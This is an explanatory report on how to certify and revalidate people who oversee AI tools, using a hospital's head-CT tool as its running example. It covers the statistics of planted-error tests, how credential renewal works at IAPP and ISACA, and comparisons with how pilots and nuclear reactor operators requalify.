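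A shared vocabulary is still useful because it should help experts and engineers work together. A radiologist who knows what "calibration" means, for example, can explain a suspicion to an engineer in one sentence. But someone can know how often an AI makes errors and still fail to detect them. People in Vicente and Matute's experiments followed the AI's bad advice even though they estimated its error rate almost correctly, and most of them would have passed a written question on how often it failed.

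Knowledge exams can cover many topics in a few hours, a computer can mark them, and thousands of people in different countries can take the same one. A planted-error test needs realistic cases from one field, outputs from a particular system and a verified answer for each case. It also covers only the kinds of error that the examiners thought to include. A certifying body could use a written exam to screen candidates cheaply, then give the planted-error test to those who pass.

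### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose that a hospital wants evidence that an overseer catches at least 80 per cent of errors. An overseer whose true catch rate is exactly 80 per cent has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of catching two errors out of two. The chance of a perfect score shrinks with each further error:

0.8¹³ = 0.055

0.8¹⁴ = 0.044

Fourteen is therefore the smallest number for which a perfect score would occur less than 5 per cent of the time at a catch rate of 80 per cent or below. Catching all 14 supports a rate of at least 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the number of errors needed for a minimum rate m is

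n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(m)

rounded up. This gives 5 errors for a minimum of 50 per cent, 29 for 90 per cent and 59 for 95 per cent.

A test this short is very hard on good overseers. Someone who catches 90 per cent of errors, well above the requirement, has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 14 in a row. Allowing a few misses in a longer test helps without making it easier for someone at 80 per cent to pass:

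| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 80% | Passes if 90% | Passes if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 5% | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4% | 41% | 81% |

For an overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors to pass four times in five, the test would need about 80 planted errors, with around ten misses allowed. Unlimited retakes would undo this precision. An overseer who catches 80 per cent of errors and took the 14-error test five times, with new errors each time, would have a 20 per cent chance of passing at least once.

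An overseer who rejects every output also catches all 14 errors, so the test has to include correct outputs. By the same reasoning, accepting 29 out of 29 correct outputs supports the claim that an overseer's false-alarm rate is no more than 10 per cent (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). The shortest test of both abilities therefore has 43 outputs and allows no mistakes. An excellent overseer who catches 95 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects only 2 per cent of correct outputs would pass about 27 per cent of the time.

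The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble those the overseer will meet. A test made up of fourteen missed bleeds doesn't show whether an overseer can spot badly calibrated scores, which would need a separate test. Difficulty matters too. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study caught large errors far more often than small ones, so a test with only large errors could certify people who would miss small ones.

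Errors are also much rarer at work than in a short test. If half the outputs are wrong, a candidate soon learns to expect mistakes and looks harder than usual. With one error in 20, a test with 14 errors needs 280 outputs, which would take 14 hours at three minutes each. An employer could instead plant errors in ordinary work over several months and have someone ready to remove any the overseer misses before they affect a patient. This would also show whether certified overseers still pay attention when they are busy.

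### Is it too early to certify anyone?

Certifying people now could entrench ideas that later turn out to be wrong. The UK government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated body and a professional standard. It also warned that certifying assurance processes could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. An exam based on such metrics would spread them, and people who had paid to learn them would have a reason to defend them.

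Employers and buyers need some evidence in the meantime, though. According to techUK, investors, insurers and procurement teams already ask for proof that someone competent has checked an AI system. If there is no good certificate, they will probably accept a poor one. But this need may be weaker than certification bodies suggest, since few respondents to the IAPP's survey saw the lack of certification as a challenge.

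One way to design certification is to update it often. *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that ISACA is revising its certifications and training faster than before. But two people with the same certificate may then have passed quite different exams, so an employer would need to see the date and the syllabus.

The risk of locking in an immature standard also depends on what the exam tests. A syllabus can go out of date within months, but the requirement to catch 80 per cent of serious errors doesn't depend on any theory of how AI works, so examiners can keep it and replace the errors planted in the exam when the system changes. The certificate could name the AI system and the type of case, and report the holder's catch rate and false-alarm rate instead of just a pass. It would be less portable than ISACA's or the IAPP's certificates, because a radiologist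 who moved to a hospital with a different AI tool would need another test.

Some employers may not need a public certificate. ISO/IEC acknowledges that other qualifications can suit some jobs better, particularly in public services and government. An army could test its officers on its own classified systems and authorise those who pass. A single hospital could do the same for its radiologists in 2027 without waiting for a profession to form, as long as the people who set the test did not buy the tool.

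## What happens to a certificate when the AI changes?

A certificate shows that a person met a standard on a particular day, with the AI system then in use. A capability change is a new model, tool or degree of autonomy that alters what an AI system can do or how it fails. Suppliers may make several such changes before a certificate is due for renewal. Revalidation means checking that the person is still competent, either on a set date or after a change in the AI.

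METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks how quickly models improve. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, a three-year certificate spans ten doublings:

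36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A two-year certificate spans 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A thousandfold increase would bring them to tasks that take one person about 14 years. The trend may not last that long, but an employer should expect the AI at renewal to be very different from the AI at the time of the exam.

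### How quickly does an overseer's knowledge go out of date?

An overseer's knowledge does not go out of date at the rate that the AI's reach doubles. A brain bleed looks the same on a scan whichever model has analysed it, and the arithmetic of false alarms doesn't change either. Knowledge of the particular system, such as the fact that the head-CT tool does worse on patients who have had brain surgery, can become wrong overnight when the hospital installs a new version. But if the hospital kept the same version for three years, ten doublings could pass without making any of that knowledge wrong. A new scanner could also make some of it wrong, even if the AI stayed the same.

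Counting updates gives a better estimate. Suppose each update leaves 80 per cent of what an overseer knows about the tool's failures still true, and the supplier issues two updates a year. After three years, about a quarter would still be true (0.8⁶ = 0.26). The real percentage would vary between updates and need not follow the gain in capability. A small improvement might move the tool's errors to a part of the brain where radiologists have never had to look for them, while a large one might leave the same kinds of error but make them rarer.

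The time horizon matters more for what overseers have to do. As models complete longer tasks, employers can assign them longer tasks and review their output less often. A radiologist certified to check flagged scans has not shown that they can supervise an agent that works for a whole day between reviews. Retesting them on flagged scans would not help, because the job has changed.

### Renewal by education credits

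The main AI credentials rely on hours of education for renewal. The IAPP (2025) requires holders of its AI governance certificate to earn 20 credits every two years, usually at one credit per hour, or retake the exam. A holder could reach 20 credits with one online IAPP course (13 credits), 200 pages of reading (5) and two hours of web conferences (2). The IAPP audits a random selection of holders for proof that they did the activities, but does not require proof that they learned anything.

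ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026) requires ten hours of continuing education a year, and 30 over three years, for its AI audit and AI security certificates. All 30 must match the exam outline. ISACA counts 50 minutes as an hour, so the 30 hours take 25 hours to complete. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?* sets the same totals for the AI risk certificate. ISACA is more lenient with older certificates such as CISA, whose holders can spend 30 of their 120 hours on subjects like leadership.

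| Credential | Term | Education required | Exam at renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, AI governance | 2 years | 20 credits | Only if the holder prefers it |
| ISACA, AI audit | 3 years | 10 hours a year, 30 in total | Not required |
| ISACA, AI security | 3 years | 10 hours a year, 30 in total | Not required |
| ISACA, AI risk | 3 years | 10 hours a year, 30 in total | Not required |

Holders of the audit certificate must also keep the qualification they used to apply for it, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*. ISACA revokes the certificate of anyone who doesn't comply, and getting it back normally requires passing the exam again. Holders therefore face a second exam mainly if they neglect the education requirement.

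The requirement also starts late. ISACA begins counting hours on 1 January of the year after certification, so a person certified in January 2027 has until the end of 2028 to report the first ten. According to ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified*, candidates for the AI security certificate have up to five years after passing the exam to apply for it, so a new certificate could be based on a five-year-old exam.

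ISACA has been updating its certifications faster. Shepherd reports that in October its board chair proposed bylaw changes that would give it "the governance agility to respond faster" to members. But a new syllabus mostly affects new candidates. Existing holders have to match their hours to the exam outline, but they could spend all 30 hours on topics that have hardly changed.

Credits suit some kinds of knowledge, such as rule changes. When the EU rewrote its AI literacy article in July 2026, a compliance officer could have learned the new wording in an hour's lecture. But credits are much weaker evidence that someone can still detect errors. They also aren't timed to changes in the AI, so a radiologist may finish the year's ten hours in January and get a new version of the tool in March.

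### How aviation grades a change

Airline pilots often move between versions of the same aircraft, and regulators have had to decide how much training each difference calls for. In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board of officials from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares the new version with the one that pilots already fly. The FAA's *AC 120-53C* (2025) describes the process, which grades differences from A to E:

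| Level | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | None until the next regular check |
| B | A lecture, video or computer-based course | A check on the task or system that changed |
| C | Practice on a device that simulates individual systems | A check on such a device |
| D | Practice on a device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | Realistic scenarios covering the differences |
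| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | A full proficiency check |

The board can set different levels for training and checking. In the guidance's sample table, a new audio system needs Level B training but a Level A check, while a new type of speedbrake needs Level D for both. Level E training can mean that pilots need a separate qualification for the new version.

The condition for Level A would be useful in AI oversight. It allows self-study for a minor change if a pilot could skip or forget the information without reducing safety. A hospital could apply the same rule to a tool update. An email would be enough for a relocated button, since radiologists who missed the email would soon find the button anyway. If the updated tool overlooked a new kind of bleed, an email would not be enough, because radiologists who didn't read it might miss those bleeds too.

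The FAA bases the harder decisions on tests with pilots. In one test, pilots fly selected manoeuvres in the aircraft they know and then, without training, in the new one. If they perform acceptably, the two aircraft handle alike. Otherwise, the new aircraft gets Level E. In another test, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course, pass a check and then usually fly in realistic conditions, with normal routes, weather and air traffic control. If pilots fail because the course was inadequate, the manufacturer can revise it and try again with different pilots. The guidance includes the realistic flying because a check samples skills only in "a limited and highly structured environment". A planted-error test has the same limitation.

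Pilots are tested both when something changes and on a regular schedule. A check on the differences does not normally postpone a pilot's next regular check, because a test on one new feature doesn't show whether the pilot can still fly well overall.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA's board put the differences from the previous 737 at Level B, so pilots could switch after a short computer-based course without simulator time. But the MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically, and the manuals did not explain it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor reading activated the software, killing 346 people.

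Boeing had a strong commercial reason to want a low training level, because it had sold the MAX to airlines partly on the promise that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. The board had therefore chosen a level without knowing the full extent of the changes. The FAA required simulator training when it let the aircraft fly again in late 2020.

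Training was only part of the problem, because MCAS also relied on a single sensor, a design fault that no course could have corrected. It is uncertain whether better-trained crews would have saved either aircraft. But a grading system can work only if the people who set the grade know what has changed. A supplier of medical AI would also have a reason to call an update minor, since hospitals may hesitate to buy a tool if their radiologists must retrain for each new version.

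US law now requires evaluations of new transport aircraft to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. A hospital that tries out a new model on its most enthusiastic radiologists could make the mistake this law was meant to prevent, because their colleagues may cope less well.

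### How reactor operators requalify

US nuclear power plants rely more on fixed schedules. The federal regulations for reactor operators, published online in the eCFR, limit each licence to a single plant. The licence expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the job. Operators must also complete continuous requalification programmes, each lasting no more than two years. They must pass a comprehensive written exam and, every year, an operating test in which they demonstrate what they would do.

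The standard programme includes 27 kinds of event or manoeuvre. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant. They must practise the rest every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Most operators will probably never see a serious loss of coolant at work, so the programme can use a simulator that behaves like the plant and has similar controls. The programme must also ensure that operators know about changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence.

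The plant's owner writes and runs the programme, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve it and can give the exams itself. AI certification could divide the work in a similar way. The hospital, which knows its tool and its patients, could write and run the test, and an outside body could occasionally bring its own planted errors to check whether the test had become too easy. The details of the US rules may change soon. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the commission expected to publish a proposed revision for comment in April 2026.

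With only an annual test, overseers would work with an updated AI for too long before being tested on it. If updates are equally likely at any time of year, the wait would average six months and could last a year. With a test every three years, the average would be 18 months. A plant's owner plans its design changes and can train operators beforehand, but a hospital may have little control over when a supplier replaces a model.

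| Basis for renewal | Example | Wait between a change and the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Education credits | IAPP and ISACA | No limit, if the holder keeps earning credits |
| Calendar | US reactor operators | Up to about a year |
| Event | Pilots moving to a new version | None, except for Level A changes |

A good certification scheme for AI overseers would need to test them both after each AI update and at regular intervals. Tests after updates show whether overseers can handle the new version, while regular tests detect skills that have faded even though the AI has not changed.

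### A new model for the head-CT tool

For example, a radiologist's certificate under an event-based scheme might cover four skills: reading scans that the AI tool hasn't flagged, discounting its output for patients who have had brain surgery, interpreting its scores, and noticing scans that never reached the server. The supplier then announces a new model.

The hospital begins by listing what has changed. It can start with the supplier's notes, but it should also run the old and new models on the same stored scans, perhaps a thousand, with known diagnoses. A radiologist can then review every scan on which the models disagree. In this invented case, the comparison shows that the new model no longer performs poorly on scans of patients who have had surgery, but it misses small bleeds next to the skull. The new model also drafts the written report, which the old one did not do.

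Next, the hospital decides which skills each change affects and how much training and testing it calls for:

| What changed | Skill affected | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons have moved | None | Email | None |
| Better after brain surgery | Discounting the output | Email | At the next annual test |
| Scores recalibrated | Interpreting scores | Short lesson | Short written check |
| Misses small bleeds next to the skull | Reading unflagged scans | Practice on real misses | Fresh planted errors |
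| Drafts the written report | Checking text against the scan (new skill) | Practice on real drafts | Fresh planted errors |
| Server connection unchanged | None | None | At the next annual test |

The planted errors have to be new, because the radiologist may remember the old ones and the new model may not make them. The hospital could borrow another idea from the FAA, which first checks test pilots in an aircraft they already know. If the radiologist begins with a few cases from the old model and does badly on those too, the update is probably not the cause.

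Until the radiologist passes, the hospital restricts only the duties that depend on the affected skills. The radiologist can keep reading scans but writes reports without the drafts, and a colleague who has passed also reads every scan that the new model did not flag. Nobody will have passed on the first day, so the hospital needs to keep the old version running while a first group takes the test. Anyone who fails practises on the type of error they missed and takes another test with different cases.

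Some changes are too large for this approach. If the tool began sending reports to emergency doctors without a radiologist's approval, the job would change from checking the tool's outputs to monitoring the system. The new job would be equivalent to Level E, and the hospital would have to analyse it and certify people for it separately.

### Testing a few people first

Testing everyone after every update may be unnecessary. The FAA's board uses a small number of pilots to decide what training the others will need, and a hospital could do the same. Five radiologists with no training on the new model could each review cases containing 14 planted errors from it. If they miss no more than 8 of the 70, the result supports a catch rate of at least 80 per cent for the group. A group that catches 90 per cent of errors would pass about three-quarters of the time, whereas a single radiologist with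 the same catch rate would catch all 14 only about a quarter of the time.

If the group passes, and also accepts enough correct outputs, the hospital may only need to email everyone else. If the group fails, people need training before they use the new model. The result is an average, so it could hide one radiologist who misses half the errors. The five must also be representative of their colleagues.

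The group's result can also help the hospital decide whether to delay the update. Suppose that the old model makes 100 serious errors a year and its overseers catch 80 per cent, so 20 get through. The new model makes only 60. If H is the share of the new model's errors that unprepared overseers catch, switching at once is safer when

60 × (1 − H) < 20

which means that H has to be above 67 per cent. A fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 per cent would not justify keeping the old model, but a fall to 50 per cent would, since 30 errors a year would then get through. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a hospital should be more cautious if the new model's errors are worse.

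### What does retesting cost?

The shortest test described in the last section has 43 outputs, 14 of them wrong. At three minutes per output, testing two skills takes 4.3 hours. If the supplier issues six updates in three years and each affects two skills, an overseer will spend 26 hours on tests, about the same as the 25 clock hours that ISACA's education requirement takes. Retesting all four skills after every update would take 52 hours.

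Preparing the tests may take longer than taking them. If experts need an hour to find and verify each case, one update requires 86 hours of preparation. A hospital with 20 overseers would spend another 86 hours on the tests themselves, so preparation would double the total time. A hospital with one overseer would spend 20 times as long preparing the test as the overseer spends taking it. Hospitals that use the same tool could share the preparation, as long as they kept the cases secret.

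Some employers would have to build all of this from nothing. Maundrill cites a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 people in fields such as security, audit and risk, in which 32 per cent said their organisation gave no employees AI training. Such an employer could at least test a few people first to find out whether an update requires training.

### Who decides that something has changed?

The supplier, the hospital and the overseer each have a reason to avoid a retest. The supplier knows about an update first but wants it to seem routine. The hospital has to pay for the tests and find cover for anyone who fails, and the overseer risks losing duties. In aviation, the FAA usually decides when a manufacturer must propose training. Most fields have no equivalent regulator for AI overseers, so the certification body is probably the best choice to decide when a retest is needed. It could publish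 a list of triggers in advance, which would leave less room for argument when an update arrives.

The list should include a new model, a new tool or permission, and any reduction in human review. It should also cover changes around the AI, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients, and serious errors that an overseer missed. A scheme could treat every listed change as something certified people must report under ISO/IEC 17024:2012, so overseers would have to report it even if their employer preferred to ignore it.

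None of this helps if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. A hospital can try to prevent that with a contract that requires a version number on every output, advance notice of updates and the right to keep using the old version for a few months. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, and a supplier might not regard a small adjustment as an update.

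A hospital can also look for unannounced changes itself by putting the same stored scans through the tool every week. If the tool normally gives identical results for identical scans, any difference means that something has changed. Suppose that an update alters the output for 2 per cent of scans. The chance that at least one of 200 stored scans reveals it is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.98

With 50 scans, the chance falls to 64 per cent. Generative AI is harder to monitor because its answers can vary even when the model stays the same, so the hospital would have to compare error rates over many runs. Stored scans also can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, because they came from the old one. To catch such problems, someone still has to track alert rates and disagreements in current work.

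### What if the overseer's own skill fades?

Overseers can become less competent even when they know everything about the new model, because using AI may weaken the skill they rely on to check it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They included only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

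If the AI caused the fall, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. They may have become used to waiting for the highlight. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas than those examined before it. The study also covered only about six months, so it can't show whether the effect would grow or fade.

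AI can also have the opposite effect. In He and colleagues' second experiment, students became better at judging lung scans without AI after practising with it. They were beginners who learned from the AI for an afternoon, whereas the Polish doctors already had the skill and used AI in their daily work. Both results could be right if AI teaches people what to look for but gives them less reason to check for themselves once they have learned it.

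An overseer needs to be able to read scans unaided even if the AI is always available, because finding a bleed that the tool has missed is the same task as finding one without the tool. A radiologist who has stopped searching unflagged scans carefully may still have excellent results on every scan that the tool reads correctly, so the tool's accuracy would hide the problem.

None of the renewal rules for AI credentials would detect this. ISACA's auditors must keep their earlier qualification active, but they can do that with education credits too. A medical certificate that added an AI exam to a radiology licence would have the same weakness if the licence did not require radiologists to prove they could still read scans.

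The nuclear rules require regular practice. To keep an active licence, a power reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job. A hospital could similarly require radiologists to read a certain number of scans each quarter without the AI tool, and have anyone who misses the target work alongside a colleague for a time.

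Stored scans are better for this than new patients' scans because no patient has to go without the benefit of the AI. They also make a decline easier to detect. A clinic using ordinary results would need about 820 patients before a fall like the one in Poland and 820 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it, far more than most doctors examine in a few months. The hospital already knows which stored scans contain a bleed, so it can include as many of these as it likes and compare each radiologist's results with their own from the year before.
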